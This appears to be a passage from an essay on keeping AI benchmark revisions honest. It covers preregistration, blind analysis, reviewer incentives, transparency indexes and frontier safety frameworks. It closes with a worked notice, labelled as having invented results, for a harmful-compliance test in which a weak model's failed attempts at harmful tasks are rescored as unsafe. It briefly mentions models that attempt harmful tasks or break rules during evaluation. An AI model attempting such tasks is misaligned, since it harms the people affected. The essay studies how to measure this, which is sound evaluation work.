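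Different benchmarks rarely share questions, but many models have been tested on several of them, so Epoch AI's index uses those models to link the benchmarks. This lets Epoch AI compare models released so far apart that no single benchmark could distinguish between all of them. The comparisons are only as reliable as the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability.

### Deciding in advance when to revise

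Evaluators who keep perfect records may still revise a benchmark only when they dislike the result. They can guard against this by announcing beforehand which events will trigger a review. For the harmful-compliance test, a review might follow if more than 5% of outputs are unusable, or if a program that always gives the same answer outscores a real model. Neither trigger depends on which model ranks first. Expert complaints can also trigger a review, if the evaluators ask the same panel about every release and review all the models whenever anyone objects.

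Vaccaro offers a template for preregistration, which means publishing a study's methods and planned analyses before collecting the data. Researchers record the exact model version, the full prompts and how they treat refused or malformed answers. If a model marks the answers, they also record its version and instructions.

Researchers also report in the template how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Otherwise, they could try many scoring rules and register only the one they liked. Outsiders can't verify this count, so it is safer to register a rule before the next model exists.

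Vaccaro notes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if researchers had less freedom to select. But researchers choose which studies to register, so those studies may differ in other ways.

Preregistration works poorly for models that change every few months, because evaluators can't foresee every new behaviour. For example, METR's usual way of scoring rule-breaking attempts was not enough by itself for GPT-5.6 Sol. In such cases, evaluators can publish the result under the registered rule and add other analyses, labelled as later additions. People will then quote whichever number suits them, but publishing only one number would prevent them from choosing between the analyses.

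### Hiding the answer during the revision

Particle physicists often hide their results from themselves until they have settled the analysis. Fermilab's Muon g-2 experiment measures the magnetism of a particle called the muon. Two people outside the team set the experiment's clock to a slightly different frequency and kept the value secret, so every result the team calculated was off by an unknown amount. The physicists could look for errors and argue about methods, but they couldn't tell which choices moved the answer towards the one they expected. They learned the frequency only after settling the analysis, and announced the result in 2021.

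The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommended this practice, called blind analysis, to other sciences in *Blind analysis* (2015). It prevents the habit Feynman described, since physicists who don't know their result can't stop looking for errors because it seems right.

Benchmark evaluators could replace models' names with codes and change the codes with each batch of transcripts, so that nobody revising the rule can add up a model's total. This takes little effort, since one colleague can keep the key. But models often have recognisable styles, and reviewers who use them every day may guess which is which.

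Blinding can also hide useful warnings. Epoch found that Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, although guessing among the four options would give 25%. The model often lost points because its answers were in the wrong format. Analysts who couldn't see its score might have missed the formatting problem. One person outside the revision could monitor the real scores and report such faults to the analysts without naming the model.

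### Choosing the reviewers

In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor suggests treating benchmarks like open-source software, so that anyone can report a fault or submit a fix. This brings in many more reviewers for little money. However, developers have much more reason to report items their model failed unfairly than items it passed by luck, so public fault reports will tend to be one-sided. To correct for this, the benchmark's maintainers could add a random sample of passes and failures to each batch of reports and have someone review all the items without knowing which were reported.

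If experts' objections prompted a revision, the maintainers can also split the panel. Half the experts help write the new rule, and the other half predict where the next few models will rank. Comparing the rule's rankings with these held-out predictions can show whether it captures more than the first group's opinions about particular models. This method needs twice as many experts, and both halves may share the same mistake.

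Ideally, the person who approves the revision has no stake in the scores. OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks were useful, but its own models compete on those benchmarks. OpenAI also says that capability measurements inform decisions under its safety framework. A high score can help sell a model, while a low one may spare the company from adding safeguards, so outsiders can't assume that a developer's bias runs in one direction.

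Revisions are harder to check when a benchmark's items are secret. Epoch publishes models' full answers for most of the tests it runs, but for FrontierMath it publishes them for only 10 public questions, to keep the rest out of training data. Most outsiders therefore could not have found the errors that Epoch later corrected. Gabor accepts that open review works poorly for private benchmarks.

Evaluators who keep their questions private can still allow some checks. They can publish a cryptographic hash of the questions and answers, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Others can use it to confirm that an answer key is the original one, but not that the key is right. Evaluators can also show the full set to independent reviewers who agree to keep it confidential, and publish the questions they delete, which no longer need protecting.

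### Current practice

*BetterBench* (Reuel et al., 2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria and found that most didn't report statistical significance or make their results easy to replicate. The maintenance criteria included working code and a way to report problems. The paper also recommended version numbers, but left them out of the scoring, along with other practices that depend on context or are hard for outsiders to verify.

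Newer benchmarks may be no better documented than older ones. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. Ghaderi was the only scorer, so another reader might give somewhat different marks. None of the eight agent papers stated what it cost to run the models, and none fully identified the software environment. If missing details prevent others from rerunning the original test, they can't check how a revision changed it.

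Some organisations, such as Artificial Analysis, do better. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page gives version numbers for most of the tests in its index and lists retired ones separately. For example, it shows that the index now uses version 4.0 of the Terminal-Bench test and no longer uses version 2.1.

A change log can't help when developers switch to quoting a different benchmark. Baack and colleagues collected 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing models in 2025. Of these, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in just one announcement.

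In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, in which it rates other organisations' benchmarks and the field's most popular tests. It grades each benchmark as Verified or Flawed, or reports that there is too little information to decide. Of the eight benchmarks in the batch it announced on 23 October, one was Verified, three were Flawed and four were too poorly documented for a verdict.

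Epoch has graded SWE-bench Verified as Flawed. It had previously estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's tasks contained errors, well below the share OpenAI's audit found. Epoch also publishes its own benchmarks, which someone else should review.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere rate how much AI developers disclose, shows how changing criteria can make scores hard to compare. Its first two editions used the same 100 indicators, and the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. But those scores weren't strictly comparable, because the researchers had started asking developers to submit information and had added companies. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and more new companies, and the average fell to 40. Developers may well have become more secretive, but the averages alone can't show how much. Researchers could use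 the unchanged indicators to compare companies that appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions.

The most serious gap is in developers' safety frameworks, because changing one can change what a company must do before it releases a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) rated 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, with scores ranging from 8% to 34%. Some commitments appeared to have weakened over time without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues warn that without change logs and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has adapted its framework sensibly or weakened it.

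They also want companies to state how much risk they will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. If a company later relaxed a threshold, outsiders could ask whether the new one still kept risk below that level. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining such a limit.

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. But the law also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. To make that justification easy to check, a company could state what the old threshold would have required for its current models.

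### A notice for the harmful-compliance test

Counting failed attempts as unsafe fits the stated construct of the harmful-compliance test if the attempts were real. The evaluators therefore plan two checks and write down in advance which results would make them drop the scoring change.

For the first check, the evaluators cut each transcript off before the outcome, because all 170 failed attempts came from the weak model and hiding the models' names won't be enough. They mix 40 failed attempts with 40 completed tasks and 40 refusals, and ask outside reviewers whether the agent had set out to do the harmful task. For the second check, they write 50 new harmful requests that any model could complete. If the weak model refuses only 10% of requests, it should refuse about five of these.

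Their notice, with invented results, might read:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.0 becomes 2.0. The new score is called "refusal"; the old one continues as "harm avoided". |
| Trigger | Researchers objected that the weak model ranked first. We had seen both models' scores, and none of our preregistered triggers applied. |
| Change | A failed attempt at a harmful task counts as unsafe. It used to count as safe. |
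| Reason | The test is meant to measure willingness, and a model can be willing but incompetent. |
| Expected direction | No score can rise. Models with many failed attempts will fall the most. |
| Strong model | Old score 75%, new score 75% |
| Weak model | Old score 95%, new score 10% |
| Rule we rejected | Leaving failed attempts out would give 75% and 67%. |
| What would have counted against the change | Reviewers judge fewer than 32 of the 40 failed attempts to be real, or the weak model refuses more than 15 of the 50 easy requests. |
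| What we found | Reviewers judged 36 of the 40 to be real. The weak model refused 6 of the 50. |
| Next test | We will keep this rule for the next three models and publish both scores for each. |

The expected direction is weak evidence here, because the evaluators already had the transcripts and could work out the new scores in a minute. The easy requests are a better test, since nobody had run them when the evaluators set the limit of 15.

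The reviewers also found that four of the 40 failed attempts weren't real attempts, perhaps because the model had misunderstood the request. If the same is true of a tenth of all 170 failed attempts, and those cases should count as safe, the weak model's refusal score would be about 18%. It would still rank far below the strong model.
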